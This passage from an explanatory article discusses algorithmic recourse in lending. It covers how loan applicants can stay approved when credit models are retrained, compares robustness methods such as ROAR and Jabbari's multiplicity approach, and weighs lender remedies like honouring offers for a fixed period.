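The invented applicant has to save more if she wants protection against retraining. If her credit history is fixed and the model stays the same, she has to save 2,000 more than she has now. Suppose the threshold stays at 12 but retraining could reduce the weights by 0.1 in total. In the worst case, the whole reduction falls on the savings weight, so she needs $0.9s + 6 \ge 12$, or savings of about 6,667, which is 2,667 more than she has now. If *each* weight could fall by 0.1, she would need 3,000 more than she has now.

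Kyaw and colleagues compared their algorithm with ROAR, Upadhyay and colleagues' earlier method, on German credit and US small business loans. They measured a "price" that combines the risk of rejection with the effort required. For logistic regression, ROAR's price was between 21% and 2,500% higher than their algorithm's under the same limit on model change. The largest percentages come from cases where the best price was close to zero, but the results do show that poor search methods caused some of the extra risk and effort attributed to robustness.

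The new method compared less favourably when the researchers used models trained on later small business loans. It did best when the aim was a high chance of approval, but a version of ROAR did better when the target was lower. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that the real model may have changed more than their limit allowed. For neural networks, the algorithm uses a linear approximation, and no method they tried guaranteed approval in the worst case. The algorithm also doesn't account for action sets while it searches, so the applicant may be unable to follow its advice.

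Recourse may also fail if a lender switches to a completely different kind of model, rather than just making small changes to the weights. Many models can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for the same person, a situation known as *predictive multiplicity*. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) presents a method that searches for one action that would lead to approval under a whole set of such models. It works like a game in which one player proposes an action within the cost budget and the other puts more weight on the models least favourable to it, and they repeat this many times.

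The German credit results show how much recourse depends on the choice of model. With 24 linear models and a budget of 2 units, an average of 92.5% of people had a successful action under a given model. Only 64.4% had one under every model, even if the action could differ between models. For 57.2%, a single action satisfied all 24, and Jabbari's method found one for 57.1%. With a budget of 5, it found one for 99.7%. So with more effort, people can often find an action that still works when the model changes, but within a realistic budget, many who have recourse today may have no such action.

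Protection against known models may not extend to new ones. At the smaller budget, the German credit success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.5% when Jabbari required approval from 50 models that the search hadn't used. On Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 100% to zero, while a competing method that allows for a continuous range of models still reached 99%. A lender that uses the first method therefore needs a set of models that represents those it might deploy.

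### Making an offer last

Most of these methods protect applicants by requiring them to do more. The lender could instead take on some of the risk, and has better reason to because it decides when to replace the model.

The simplest approach is to honour an old offer for a fixed period, whatever the current model predicts. Olckers and Walsh assume that the lender keeps its promise to anyone who completes the required action, and Apple's 14-day window is a limited version of this. Neither source establishes how long an offer should last. It would have to last long enough for the applicant to complete the action, such as building up two more years of credit history.

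A lender with limited places would also have to reserve some. Suppose 100 people hold offers and each has an independent 20% chance of finishing. Reserving 27 places, rather than all 100, would be enough about 97% of the time. The lender would have to make fewer new loans while it held those places.

A lender could also constrain the next model, though the papers discussed here don't propose this. For a linear classifier, each outstanding offer adds one condition to the training problem, $w \cdot (x + a) \ge \theta$, where $x + a$ is the point that the applicant was told to reach and $\theta$ is again the threshold. But the new model must then approve everyone with those features, even if such applicants often default in recent data. Honouring offers individually limits the exception to the people who received them.

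A looser constraint would limit how far the weights can move. If the lender kept its threshold at 12 and the total change in weights below 0.1, the applicant who saved 2,667 would be certain of approval. The lender would then be promising what Kyaw and colleagues assume about future models, but its model would adapt more slowly.

A lender could also promise only a probability, for example that 95% of people who complete their steps will be approved. Ceccon and colleagues' reliability measures this probability, but the lender would need evidence to support the promise. Suppose 300 people finish and 285 are approved. If their cases are independent, the lender could claim with 95% confidence that the approval rate is at least about 92%. But if all 300 faced the same new model, their results are evidence about only one update. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of updates leave old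 offers valid, the lender would need 59 updates in a row without a failure. At four updates a year, that would take nearly 15 years.

Honouring offers is therefore the most dependable of these remedies, but it would also change which offers a lender makes. In Olckers and Walsh's example, if keeping old promises costs the lender an extra 0.1 for each person who finishes, the minimum chance of being profitable that an applicant needs to get an offer of recourse rises from 36.2% to 40.0%. Applicants between those figures are rejected instead. A rule that made lenders honour their offers, without requiring them to make any, would make recourse more reliable for some people and take it away from others.
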